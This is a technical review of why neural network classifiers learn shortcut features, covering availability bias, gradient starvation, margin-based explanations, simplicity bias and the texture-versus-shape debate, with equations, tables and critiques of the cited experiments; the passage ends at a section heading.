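Hermann and colleagues also derived an availability bias mathematically for networks with one hidden layer. When such a network is very wide, kernel regression approximates its training. The network's output for a new input then depends on how similar that input is to each training example. The neural tangent kernel, which is determined by the architecture, measures this similarity. It is the dot product of the two inputs being compared if the activations are linear, and a function of their lengths and the angle between them if the activations are ReLU.

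The researchers calculated how the network's predictions would shift if feature $i$ became slightly more available. They measured the alignment between the original and the altered predictions, and took its derivative with respect to the change in availability. If this sensitivity, $\zeta_i$, is greater in size for the more available feature, the network has an availability bias. For a linear network, the two sensitivities are always equal. For a ReLU network,

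$$\text{sign}\big((|\zeta_1| - |\zeta_2|)(\alpha_1 - \alpha_2)\big) = \text{sign}\big((\alpha_1^2\mu_1^2 - \alpha_2^2\mu_2^2)(\alpha_1 - \alpha_2)\big)$$

A result of +1 means a bias towards the more available feature, and −1 means a bias towards the less available one. If the features are equally predictive, $\mu_1 = \mu_2$ and the result is +1 whenever their availabilities differ. If they are not equally predictive, the result is +1 only if the more available feature also has the larger product $\alpha\mu$.

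A predictivity of 0.90 corresponds to a mean of about 1.28, and 0.85 to about 1.04. The shortcut therefore dominates once it is more than 1.28 / 1.04 ≈ 1.24 times as available as the core feature. Below that ratio the core feature dominates, even though it is less available. The same calculation for weaker shortcuts gives:

| Shortcut predictivity | Mean $\mu_s$ | Availability ratio at which the shortcut starts to dominate a core feature of 0.90 |
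|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.28 | 1.00 |
| 0.85 | 1.04 | 1.24 |
| 0.80 | 0.84 | 1.52 |
| 0.70 | 0.52 | 2.44 |
| 0.60 | 0.25 | 5.06 |

These ratios are small next to the 64-fold amplification in the experiments. If they held for real classifiers, a modest difference in size would be enough to make a network follow a much weaker cue. But they depend on several approximations:

- The network has a single fully connected hidden layer and is so wide that its kernel stays fixed, which means that training does not change what the hidden units respond to.
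- A quadratic function, $\frac{815}{3072}(1+u)^2$, replaces the exact ReLU formula, where $u$ is the cosine of the angle between two inputs.
- The spread of each class around its mean is close to zero.
- The sensitivities describe a very small change in availability. They are equal in size up to the eighth derivative and first differ at the ninth, so the formula gives the direction of the bias but says little about its strength.

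The assumption about spread is the biggest problem for the figure of 1.24. The theorem behind the figure assumes a spread close to zero, in which case the classes hardly overlap and both features predict the label almost perfectly. But a predictivity of 0.85 means that the classes overlap, and converting it to a mean of 1.04 assumes a standard deviation of 1.

Hermann and colleagues checked their approximations by running kernel regression on 50 training examples with both the quadratic and the exact ReLU kernel. They found the same pattern as in the theory, which supports replacing the ReLU kernel with the quadratic one. But the standard deviation in the check was 0.01 and the smallest mean was 0.1, so the classes still did not overlap.

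Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, call the assumption of small spread "somewhat risky" because real images of a class vary a lot. They studied a linear network trained on several clusters of examples, with most examples in clusters that share a shortcut. If the cluster means $m_k$ are at right angles to one another, the size of the weight that the best linear network gives to the direction of cluster $k$ is

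$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k \lVert m_k \rVert}{\sigma^2 + \pi_k \lVert m_k \rVert^2}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the training data and $\sigma^2$ is the average variance within clusters. Take a cluster with 45% of the examples and one with 5%, both with means of length 1. When the variance is 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83, which is nearly equal. When it is 1, they are 0.31 and 0.05, so the larger cluster has more than six times the influence. This effect comes from how many examples carry a feature, which differs from amplification, but assuming a tiny spread would hide it.

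The theoretical result that linear networks have no availability bias depends on how bias is measured. In the theory of Hermann and colleagues, changing a feature's availability only multiplies a linear network's prediction function by a constant, and the alignment measure is unaffected by constant factors. The function still weights each hidden feature $z_i$ in proportion to $\alpha_i^2\mu_i$, which favours the amplified one. The evidence about reliance comes from the experiments, where trained linear networks had relatively little bias.

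The figure of 1.24 therefore cannot be carried over to a deep network. The bias grew with depth in the experiments, and a deep network's kernel usually changes as it learns. Nor can anyone measure a single $\alpha$ for a bird or a beach in a photograph. The theory does explain how a less predictive feature can dominate, since the formula multiplies availability by the class mean, and a high value of one can make up for a low value of the other.

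### Birds, backgrounds and smiles

To test whether the same trade-off occurs in photographs, Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on about 1,200 images from Waterbirds. They fixed the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and varied the background's. As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose on images where bird and background matched and fell sharply on images where they conflicted. An optimal classifier's accuracy would have changed far less. The pattern was similar on CelebA, with "attractive" as the label and smiling as the non-core feature. The CelebA result is less convincing because attractiveness is a matter of opinion, and a smile may have influenced the people who labelled the photographs.

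The researchers then changed how available the background was. In separate experiments they enlarged the bird, removed one to eight patches of background around it, removed the colour from the background, blurred it, or added noise to it. They trained at least 500 networks for each type of change. All of these changes made the networks rely more on the bird. For example, networks trained on larger birds or colourless backgrounds classified more of the conflicting images correctly. The changes also affected a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, even though the researchers retrained only its last layer. Pretraining had already made this network less dependent on the background.

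### Is availability a circular explanation?

Hermann and colleagues define availability as whatever makes a network more likely to use a feature than a purely statistical account would predict. Taken alone, this definition cannot explain why a network relies on a feature. If we call the background more available because the network used it more than predicted, we cannot then give its availability as the reason. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* identifies a shortcut by how a model performs on examples where features conflict, which is useful for finding shortcuts but similarly cannot explain why the model relies on them.

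The first Waterbirds result is open to this objection, because Hermann and colleagues inferred that the background was more available from network behaviour that its predictivity could not explain. The experiments with amplification, nesting and object size are not circular, because the researchers set availability before training. Their prediction could also have failed, because amplifying a feature does not guarantee that a network will overuse it. Linear networks trained on amplified shortcuts showed relatively little bias.

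The changes to the photographs fall in between. The researchers chose them in advance, but removing patches or adding noise also destroys information about the background. With most of the scene missing, a classifier may be unable to tell a lake from a meadow, so the background becomes less predictive as well as less available. Turning the background grey could have the same effect to a lesser extent.

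Another way to avoid circularity is to measure how easily a feature can be extracted without relying on the trained network's answers. In the binary-vector experiment, the network came to prefer the feature that a probe could decode before training. Lim and colleagues measure how closely a feature's labels align with the directions that the network's kernel learns fastest. In a small ReLU network trained on handwritten digits with a patch in the corner, this score rose as the patch grew from one pixel to seven by seven. This test is not circular because the researchers set the patch size themselves.

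Their results on Waterbirds and CelebA are less independent, because they chose the shortcut labels using a trained network's predictions. They also found that the score can miss a shortcut when a stronger one is present. In their linear theory, a longer cluster mean speeds up learning but can reduce the feature's weight in the final network, so a feature the network learns quickly may not be the one it relies on most.

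*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) has the most tightly controlled version, which controls availability through the length of a string of bits. The label depends on whether a randomly chosen half of the bits contains an odd or even number of ones. The network has to discover which bits count, which becomes harder as the string grows. Researchers have proposed many other measures of simplicity, including the number of straight pieces in a decision boundary and the number of parameters a model needs. Paren notes that researchers have not agreed on one, but expects most of them to be closely related in practice.

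In one experiment, Paren gave fully connected networks and transformers one perfectly predictive string and five shorter, weaker strings, each with a predictivity of 0.6. Without the weaker strings, both architectures had reliably learned strings of up to 16 bits from 8,000 examples. When the weak strings had four or six bits, both struggled to use the perfect string once it had 10 bits or more, even though they trained for ten times as many steps and reached about 99.9% accuracy on the training data. When the weak strings had two bits, both failed only when the perfect string had 14 bits or more.

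This last result does not fit a simple availability account, in which the easiest distractors should do the most harm. Longer weak strings also add irrelevant bits, which may make the perfect string harder to find or the training examples easier to memorise.

Paren's test with only two strings shows that availability alone does not determine which feature a network uses. One string had eight bits and a predictivity of 0.85, while the other had between six and twelve bits and a predictivity between 0.5 and 1. With 80,000 or more training examples, both architectures learned to use the more predictive string in every case, although the transformers needed more training steps as the dataset grew. The amplification experiments used 3,200 examples and the XOR experiment 256, so the networks in those studies may have preferred easy features partly because they had too little data to learn the hard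 ones.

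## Why does training leave useful features unused?

Networks often neglect features they could have learned, such as the hard feature in the XOR experiment. One explanation is that an image stops contributing to training once the network classifies it confidently, so little training signal is left for learning a second feature. Another is that the loss rewards large margins, and a strong shortcut is an easy way to get them. Simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple functions of the input, would also favour shortcuts if they are simpler than core features.

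### How the training signal fades

Suppose there are two classes, coded $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and the network gives an image $x$ a score $f(x)$ whose sign is its answer. The margin, $m = y f(x)$, is positive for a correct answer and grows with the network's confidence. With two classes, cross-entropy depends only on the margin, and its slope gives the strength with which an image pulls on the weights:

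$$\ell(m) = \log(1 + e^{-m}), \qquad -\frac{d\ell}{dm} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{m}}$$

| Margin | −5 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull | 0.993 | 0.5 | 0.119 | 0.007 |

Suppose 100 training images all show the core feature, while a shortcut agrees with the label in 95 and points to the wrong class in the other five. Initially, every margin is zero, so the images have a combined pull of 50. The network then learns the shortcut, which gives the 95 images a margin of 5 and the five a margin of −5. The 95 images now have a combined pull of 0.64, and the five have 4.97, or 89% of the total. All 100 images still pull towards the core feature, but their combined pull has dropped from 50 to 5.6.

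The network could still learn the core feature from the five images, but it can also lower their loss by memorising the accidental details that set each one apart. If memorising brings their margins to 5 as well, the combined pull drops to 0.67 and training nearly stops, with the core feature still unlearned.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for a similar effect, in which the most frequent features of a class slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, demonstrated it by training a network of 500 hidden units to separate two crescents of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After the researchers shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate them, the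 network used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

They also proved a version of the effect, using the same wide-network approximation as the kernel theorems on availability. The proof splits the network's scores on the training images into separate directions and treats each direction as a feature with a strength $s_j$. If $z_j^*$ is the trained network's response to feature $j$, then feature 1 starves feature 2 when

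$$\frac{d z_2^*}{d (s_1^2)} < 0$$

Pezeshki and colleagues derive this inequality for two coupled features, where feature 1 is the stronger. It means that strengthening one feature lowers the trained network's response to the other, but it doesn't give the size of the drop. A direction of this kind also need not match anything a person would call colour or shape.

If fading gradients cause the neglect, keeping the margins small should reduce it. Pezeshki and colleagues propose spectral decoupling, which does this by adding a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2} f(x)^2$ to the loss of each image. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the gradients of the penalty and the cross-entropy with respect to $f(x)$ cancel at a margin of about 1.6. The cross-entropy gradient there still has a magnitude of 0.16, about 24 times its magnitude at a margin of 5.

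The researchers tested the penalty on Coloured MNIST, where the task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The digit's colour matches the label in 80% or 90% of the training images, depending on the subset, but in only 10% of the test images. Test accuracy rose from 23.7% with ordinary training to 68.4% with the penalty. This is weaker evidence for starvation than it looks, because colour predicts the training labels better than the digit does. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so the digit predicts the label only 75% of the time. A statistically ideal classifier for the training data would therefore follow colour whenever the two conflict and score 10% on the test images. The researchers also used the test set to choose the training settings.

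In a follow-up test on images that contained only colour, the ordinary network and the penalised one both scored 9.4%, so both had learned the colour rule. But the penalised network was less confident about it, and the shape of the digit could outweigh the colour when both were present. The penalty had added a feature without removing the shortcut, as the starvation account predicts.

CelebA is a fairer test of accuracy because hair colour defines the label. Worst-group accuracy rose from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. These results came from a variant of the penalty with four settings to tune.

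### Why a large margin can require a shortcut

Cross-entropy approaches zero but never reaches it, so training keeps enlarging the weights even after the network classifies every training image correctly. As the weights grow, the images with the smallest margins dominate the loss. For example, a linear classifier might have margins of 1 and 3 on two images. If all its weights become five times as large, the margins become 5 and 15 and the losses fall to 0.0067 and 0.0000003, so the first image accounts for almost all of their combined loss.

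For a linear classifier on data that a flat boundary can separate, gradient descent therefore approaches the maximum-margin solution. This is the shortest weight vector $w$ that gives every training image a margin of at least 1:

$$\min_w \lVert w \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\, w \cdot x_i \ge 1 \text{ for every } i$$

This rule can produce a classifier that ignores a shortcut. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, consider a core feature that equals the label and a shortcut that is either $+B$ or $-B$. An image has a margin of $w_c + B w_s$ if the shortcut agrees with the label and $w_c - B w_s$ if it conflicts. Both margins must be at least 1, so putting any weight on the shortcut requires $w_c > 1$. The shortest solution is therefore $w_c = 1$ and $w_s = 0$, even if the shortcut agrees with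 the label 99% of the time.

In photographs, however, no single number equals the label. Nagarajan and colleagues fitted maximum-margin classifiers to random features of MNIST digits and found that the weight vector had to get longer as the number of images grew. They suspect that larger collections contain more unusual images, which are harder to fit. Classifying only the few images where the shortcut fails therefore takes a much shorter vector than classifying every image. The classifier with the shortest overall weight vector uses the shortcut for most images and adds small weights on the core features to handle the rest. The researchers call this a geometric skew.

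Let $r$ be the length of the core-feature vector needed for the minority images alone, divided by the length needed for all of them. With $B = 1$, Nagarajan and colleagues prove that

$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_s \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1$$

At $r = 0.04$ the shortcut's weight is at least 0.6, and at $r = 0.9$ it is at most 0.11. The theorem constrains the weight less between these values, and at $r = 0.5$ it allows anything from −0.41 to 1.

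Even without a geometric skew, a network can rely on the shortcut for a very long time. In the first steps, all images contribute about equally to the gradient, so the shortcut's weight grows in proportion to $2p - 1$, where $p$ is the share of images in which the shortcut agrees with the label. Later steps could undo this, but by then the gradients are shrinking. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the ratio of the shortcut's contribution to the core feature's shrinks only as $1/\ln t$ with training time $t$. Training for a million steps instead of a thousand would roughly halve that ratio. They call this slow correction a statistical skew, and it gets worse as $p$ rises.

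To isolate the statistical skew, they made two versions of every training image, one with a shortcut that agreed with the label and one with a shortcut that conflicted with it. They then duplicated the agreeing versions until these outnumbered the conflicting ones ten to one. Copies add no new constraints, so the maximum-margin solution stays the same. Yet a fully connected network on MNIST and a ResNet on CIFAR-10 both became more sensitive to the shortcut. Fading gradients predict this increase, but the maximum-margin solution does not. The CIFAR-10 networks trained on only 5,000 distinct images, which kept their overall accuracy low.

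### When memorising costs less than the core feature

A geometric skew needs a core feature that is costly to use. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, show that a network can neglect even a core feature that is as easy as possible. Each of their examples is a list of 300 numbers:

$$x = [\,B z,\; y,\; \delta\,]$$

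Each input has 300 numbers. The first is a shortcut $z$, which matches the label 90% of the time in training, multiplied by $B = 10$. The second is the label itself, so a classifier could use that number alone. The other 298, $\delta$, are random noise. The researchers trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples and tested it on data where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. Training accuracy was 100%, but test accuracy stayed below 40%, even after 50,000 passes through the training data. On new examples, the classifier was right about 90% of the time when the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% of the time when it didn't.

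In the earlier case of 95 and five images, using the shortcut and memorising the five conflicting images takes a smaller weight vector than using the core feature. Suppose the images have the same format. A classifier that uses only the core feature needs a weight of 1, so its weight vector has a squared length of 1. With the shortcut, a weight of 0.1 gives the 95 images a margin of 1 and adds only 0.01 to the squared length. The five conflicting images then have a margin of −1, and the weights on the noise must raise each margin by 2. An image's noise has a squared length of about 298, so memorising one image adds $2^2/298 \approx 0.013$, and memorising five adds 0.07. The total is about 0.08. Chance overlaps between the noise in different images raise it, but it stays below 1.

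Puli and colleagues prove that the maximum-margin classifier relies more on the shortcut than on the core feature if there are few conflicting examples, many noise dimensions and a large enough $B$. Its accuracy on new conflicting examples is then at most 50%. This can happen even when the classifier has fewer weights than training examples.

Puli and colleagues propose training classifiers toward equal margins. A classifier that uses only the core feature can give every example the same margin, while using a shortcut raises some margins and lowers others. They prove that, for the data above with more examples than dimensions, a linear classifier with equal margins on all training examples must rely on the core feature alone. To encourage equal margins, they introduce several "margin-control" losses, which fall until the margin reaches a threshold and then rise. One of them, σ-stitch, follows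 the ordinary loss up to the threshold and then mirrors it. Another, marg-log, adds a penalty of $\lambda \log(1 + f(x)^2)$. Spectral decoupling is also a margin-control loss.

They tested these losses on photographs, choosing the training settings either with or without group labels in the validation data. The worst-group accuracies are averages of two runs:

| Loss | CelebA, with group labels | CelebA, without | Waterbirds, with group labels | Waterbirds, without |
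|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 72.8% | 57.5% | 70.8% | 69.1% |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.4% | 70.3% | 80.5% | 78.7% |
| σ-stitch | 81.1% | 76.7% | 75.9% | 74.5% |
| marg-log | 82.8% | 74.2% | 78.2% | 77.9% |

All three losses beat cross-entropy, but the gain over a well-tuned baseline is modest. On CelebA, spectral decoupling improved on ordinary training by 43 points in the experiments of Pezeshki and colleagues but by only about 9 points in those of Puli and colleagues, mainly because the latter had a much better baseline. Changing only the learning rate and weight decay shifted the result of ordinary training by more than 20 points. Puli and colleagues suggest that large values of both keep margins from growing. Their best network from ordinary training had similar losses across the groups, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

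A penalty on large scores addresses both margins and starved gradients, so these results can't show which is responsible. Puli and colleagues point out that spectral decoupling still works on their linear data, even though those data violate an assumption in the starvation proof. This is a reason to prefer the margin explanation for this example, but it doesn't contradict the basic observation that examples contribute little to the gradient once the network classifies them correctly with high confidence.

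### Simple features crowd out complex ones

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures how simple a feature is by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes as well as that feature allows. On a linear coordinate, one class has positive values and the other negative, so a single cut separates them. On a "5-slab" coordinate, the classes alternate across five intervals, so separating them takes four cuts.

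Researchers trained fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks on data with one linear coordinate and many 5-slab coordinates, in which the two classes alternate across five intervals. Every coordinate was perfectly predictive. Shuffling the 5-slab values among the test examples changed neither the networks' answers nor their confidence, while shuffling the linear coordinate reduced performance to chance. A wide network ignored the 5-slab coordinates even when there were 249 of them. The networks were able to learn these coordinates, since they reached 100% accuracy once the linear coordinate was removed.

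Shah and colleagues built an image dataset by joining MNIST digits to CIFAR-10 photographs. One class showed a zero above a car, and the other showed a one above a truck. Four large convolutional networks, including GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet121, reached 100% accuracy but ignored the photographs completely. GoogLeNet reached 95.4% when trained on the photographs alone.

The joined images are less clear evidence than the slabs that networks prefer simple features, because nobody counted the pieces in either decision boundary. The digits were more reliable in practice, at 100% against 95.4%, and they vary less than photographs of cars and trucks. Networks would therefore favour the digits even if simplicity made no difference, for the reasons given in the earlier pixel experiments.

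Shah and colleagues also found that networks can rely on a simple feature even when a complex one is more reliable. They added noise to the linear coordinate until it predicted the label only 95% of the time, and combined it with 7-slab coordinates that predicted the label perfectly. Fully connected networks still used only the linear coordinate and had a test accuracy of about 95%. Their training accuracy was between 98% and 99.9%, so they must have memorised most of the training examples that the linear coordinate got wrong. Puli and colleagues found the same pattern in linear classifiers, but in Shah and colleagues' experiment the neglected feature was complex.

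Puli and colleagues object that simplicity explains only what a network learns first, not why it fails to learn the better feature later. Experiments with the joined images show that this failure can persist. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) repeated the experiment with labels taken from the photographs and found that out-of-distribution accuracy did not improve later, even with longer training. It also found signs that networks lose complex features present in their random starting weights. If so, a network that has learned the simple feature may have fewer complex features to build on than it had at the start.

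Networks may keep ignoring useful features because gradients shrink during training. Shah and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer quickly comes to rely on a linear coordinate and barely changes its weights on a 3-slab one. Their proof uses the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1 - m)$, whose gradient is zero for any example whose margin $m$ exceeds 1. A simple feature that perfectly predicts the labels can therefore reduce the whole training gradient to zero.

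### Are there more ways to be simple?

Scimeca and colleagues explained their cue rankings by arguing that more weight settings implement simple rules than complex ones, and they looked for direct evidence of this using DSprites. They first trained networks to rely on a chosen cue, using the whole grid of cue combinations labelled by that cue. They then perturbed the weights and retrained the networks on the diagonal images, where every cue indicates the same label.

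Networks that started near a colour solution returned to colour even after large disturbances, while those that started near a shape, scale or orientation solution drifted towards colour as the disturbance grew. The researchers used the size of the disturbance needed to change a network's cue to measure how much room that cue occupies in the space of weights. By this measure, colour occupies the most room, followed by shape, scale and orientation. The networks preferred the cues in the same order, except that ResNet20 preferred scale to shape.

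They also connected pairs of solutions by paths of weight settings along which the loss on the diagonal images stayed near zero. On the path from the colour solution to the orientation solution, the networks relied on colour until they were close to the orientation end. The method samples only a few regions of a very large space, but its results support the same conclusion.

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) found a similar effect for frequencies in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*. They trained a six-layer network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves, with 5 to 50 cycles over the input range. The network fitted the slow waves first, even when the fast ones were up to ten times as large. When they randomly disturbed a trained network's weights, the fast waves deteriorated first, which suggests that relatively few weight settings produce them. The slab data resemble a fast wave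 because the label switches back and forth along the coordinate.

Frequency here is how quickly the output changes as the input changes, not how fine the detail in an image is. A texture of thin stripes has a high image frequency, but a network may need only a slowly changing function to use it. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, 2021) distinguishes the two and reports spectral bias in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On ImageNet, the learned functions had higher frequencies for more varied classes. This may explain why networks are less likely to use a feature that varies more, though the study did not test competing cues.

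### Can simplicity be defined without looking at what networks learn?

Like availability, simplicity would be a circular explanation if it only meant "what networks learn first". The count of straight pieces avoids this because it depends only on the data, but it works only when the dataset has been built with the features as separate coordinates. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that the field lacks a general, rigorous definition of a feature, which is why earlier studies relied on partly artificial images such as the joined digits and photographs.

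Frequency can also be defined without reference to a network, but it does not always determine the order of learning. In *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019) prove that how fast a very wide network learns depends on its kernel. When inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, these networks learn low frequencies first. However, *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) shows that two-layer networks without bias terms, the constants added at each unit, cannot learn some low-frequency functions. The activation function can also change the order, according to *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022). Rahaman and colleagues found that high frequencies become easier to learn when the data lie on a more complicated surface.

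Scimeca and colleagues tried to measure the complexity of each cue directly. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, is impossible to compute in general. They used the number of parameters instead, shrinking ResNet20 to find the smallest version that could learn a cue with less than 1% training error:

| Cue | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 |
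| Scale | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 |

The order of the cues by complexity matches ResNet20's order of preference exactly. But complexity was measured with the same architecture, so the match may show only that ResNet20 prefers cues that are easy for it. The comparison isn't completely circular, because each measurement used a single cue and could have produced a different order. A stronger test would measure complexity with one kind of model and use the results to predict the preferences of another.

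Scimeca and colleagues also cite a mathematical bound according to which the probability of a function $f$ falls exponentially with its complexity:

$$p(f) \lesssim 2^{-a K(f) + b}$$

Here $K(f)$ approximates the Kolmogorov complexity, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. The bound describes networks with randomly chosen weights. Applying it to a trained network requires assuming that gradient descent ends up in regions of weight space roughly in proportion to their size.

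### Where the explanations disagree

All three explanations predict that a network will neglect a complex core feature when a strong, simple shortcut is available, so most shortcut experiments can't distinguish between them, but a few can. In this table, the margin column refers to the final maximum-margin solution for the input, and simplicity means the number of straight pieces.

| Change | Fading gradients predict | Maximum margin predicts | Simplicity predicts | Result |
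|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate images in which the shortcut agrees with the label | more reliance on the shortcut | no change | no change | more reliance |
| Penalise large margins | less reliance | less reliance | no change | less reliance |
| Add complex features that would widen the margin | the network ignores them if it learns the simple one first | the network uses them | the network ignores them | ignored |

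The last row comes from the slab experiments. A classifier that combined all the slabs with the linear coordinate would keep its boundary far from every example. The trained networks' boundaries were much closer to the examples, and small changes to the linear coordinate changed their predictions. Shah and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that networks find the boundary with the largest margin.

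Pezeshki and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two. The margin results for deep networks concern hidden-layer activations, and a network can have a large margin there but a small one in the input. They tested this on CIFAR-10 by changing each test image's pixel values slightly in the direction that most harmed the classifier. Accuracy on the changed images was 30.1% with ordinary cross-entropy training and 67.7% with spectral decoupling, although both networks classified about 93% of the original images correctly. Cross-entropy training had evidently not produced the largest possible margin in the input.

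The explanations are compatible if they describe different parts of training. A feature's simplicity, size and contrast would affect whether a network learns it first. Fading gradients would then slow the learning of the next feature, and the preference for short weight vectors would favour memorising the exceptions over learning a better rule. No single experiment has tested this whole sequence.

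### Does it matter when a cue becomes reliable?

If learning one feature leaves less training signal for the next, a network that learns the object first should rely less on a shortcut introduced later. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of timing by varying how often a texture matched the label early in training. They then continued training on images in which texture was a strong shortcut, and used cue-conflict images to measure how much the networks relied on it.

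On handwritten digits filled with textures, the effect of early training lasted through at least one pass over later images in which texture was a shortcut to the label. After that pass, a small convolutional network correctly classified 63.3% of digits whose texture conflicted with their label if texture had matched the label in 25% of the early images. Its accuracy was 12.5% if texture had matched in 75% of them, and 3.2% if it had always matched.

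The benefit was much more fragile on CIFAR-10 photographs with textures laid over them. The researchers averaged the results of a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18, each trained three times. A 10% match is chance level here, so texture carried no information during early training.

| Early match between texture and label | Correct on conflicting images before shortcut-rich training | After one pass | After 48 passes |
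|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30.5% | 4.7% | 0% |
| 50% | 15.4% | 0.6% | 0% |
| 75% | 8.8% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The column of results from before the shortcut-rich training mainly shows that networks rely less on textures that are less predictive. Only the later columns test whether early experience protects a network, and on CIFAR-10 it gave almost no protection. The starvation account may still be able to explain this. At 30.5% accuracy, the networks had learned the objects poorly, so most images would still have had small margins and would have pushed the networks strongly towards any new cue. The networks had probably learned the digits better, which could explain why more of the benefit remained on that task. Park and colleagues did not measure the margins, so this is a guess.

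In another experiment, networks first trained on degraded images with a perfectly predictive texture classified none of the CIFAR-10 images with conflicting cues correctly. Poor image quality early in training does not stop a network from relying on a texture that remains visible and reliable.

### Training as a contest between images

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* examines how random variation in training changes the outcome. Evolutionary game theory studies populations in which successful strategies spread. Here the players are training images, and each image's strategy is to train a part of the network that detects either the core feature or the shortcut. An image gets a higher payoff when its gradient points in the same direction as the average update, because the update then lowers the loss on that image more. Images occasionally switch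 strategies at random.

The researchers prove that the population comes to favour the shortcut when each update uses all the training images, and the core feature when each update uses a small random batch. Experiments on a two-class version of Coloured MNIST gave similar results. The networks learned colour quickly and relied on the digits only later. Smaller batches reduced the shortcut bias. Adding random noise to the images increased it, even though the noise contained no information about the label.

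The proof depends on strong assumptions. It covers fully connected networks with one core feature and one shortcut, and assumes that the network has already formed separate parts for the two features. It also uses the squared error, $(y - f(x))^2$, in place of cross-entropy. For labels of +1 and −1, this equals $(1 - m)^2$, which is lowest when every margin $m$ is exactly 1. The squared error therefore encourages equal margins, much like the losses of Puli and colleagues, so the theorem has little bearing on a shortcut that cross-entropy favours because it enlarges the margin.

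Small batches do not always solve the problem either. In the experiment with the noisy linear coordinate, Shah and colleagues searched over batch size and other settings. They kept the networks with the best validation accuracy, which should have selected any that had learned the perfectly predictive 7-slab features, but those networks still relied only on the linear coordinate.

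## Do image classifiers prefer texture to shape?

In 2018, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues reported in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* that convolutional networks (CNNs) trained on ordinary photographs recognise objects mainly by surface texture, such as fur or skin, while people rely on shape. This is the best-known claim about feature preference, but later researchers got different results when they changed the training method, the test images or the kind of test.

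### Cats with elephant skin

Networks could still classify images whose overall shape had been scrambled, but they did badly on sketches, which have shape and almost no texture. These findings didn't fit many researchers' assumption that a network combines edges into parts and parts into whole objects, so that its last layers respond to shape.

Geirhos and colleagues tested the two cues against each other with cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 photographs of textures, in 16 categories such as cat, bottle and truck. The elephant texture was a close-up of skin, while the bottle texture was a picture of many bottles side by side, because bottles have no typical surface. All four networks in the study classified every original photograph correctly.

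A method called neural style transfer then merged one photograph of each kind. It uses a network that has already learned from photographs, and adjusts the pixels of a new image until the network's activations meet two conditions. They must resemble the activations for the object photograph at each position, which preserves the contours. The correlations between the network's filters must also resemble those for the texture photograph. If $F_i(p)$ is the response of filter $i$ at position $p$, the correlation between filters $i$ and $j$ is

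$$G_{ij} = \sum_p F_i(p)\,F_j(p)$$

The sum runs over all positions, so it records which patterns occur together but not where. As a result, the method spreads the texture over the whole image, including the background.

The researchers generated 1,280 images, and in 1,200 of them the shape and the texture belonged to different categories. They defined shape bias as

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

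where $N_{\text{shape}}$ is the number of answers that match the shape and $N_{\text{texture}}$ the number that match the texture. Answers that match neither drop out of the calculation.

Ten people had a shape bias of 95.9%. Four convolutional networks scored lower, with AlexNet at 42.9%, GoogLeNet at 31.2%, ResNet-50 at 22.1% and VGG-16 at 17.2%. In a separate experiment, people told to ignore the shape and name the texture still showed a substantial shape bias.

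Geirhos and colleagues then removed texture as a useful cue from the training data by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. A ResNet-50 trained on the resulting dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, had a shape bias of 81%, so the architecture can learn to classify by shape. As a check, they used networks that can only process patches of 9 by 9 pixels. The correct label was among such a network's top five predictions 70% of the time on ordinary ImageNet, but only 10% of the time on Stylized-ImageNet, which suggests that small patches were no longer enough to identify the label.

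The paper also credits shape bias with better accuracy and robustness, but its figures support this only in part. The network trained on stylised images alone outperformed the ordinary network on most distortions in one set of tests. But on a standard benchmark of 15 image corruptions, its error score was 77.3, slightly worse than the ordinary network's 76.7, and object detectors built on it were no better. Training on stylised and ordinary images together lowered the error score to 69.3 and improved object detection. The greater variety of images may explain these gains just as well as a preference for shape does.

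### How training images are cropped

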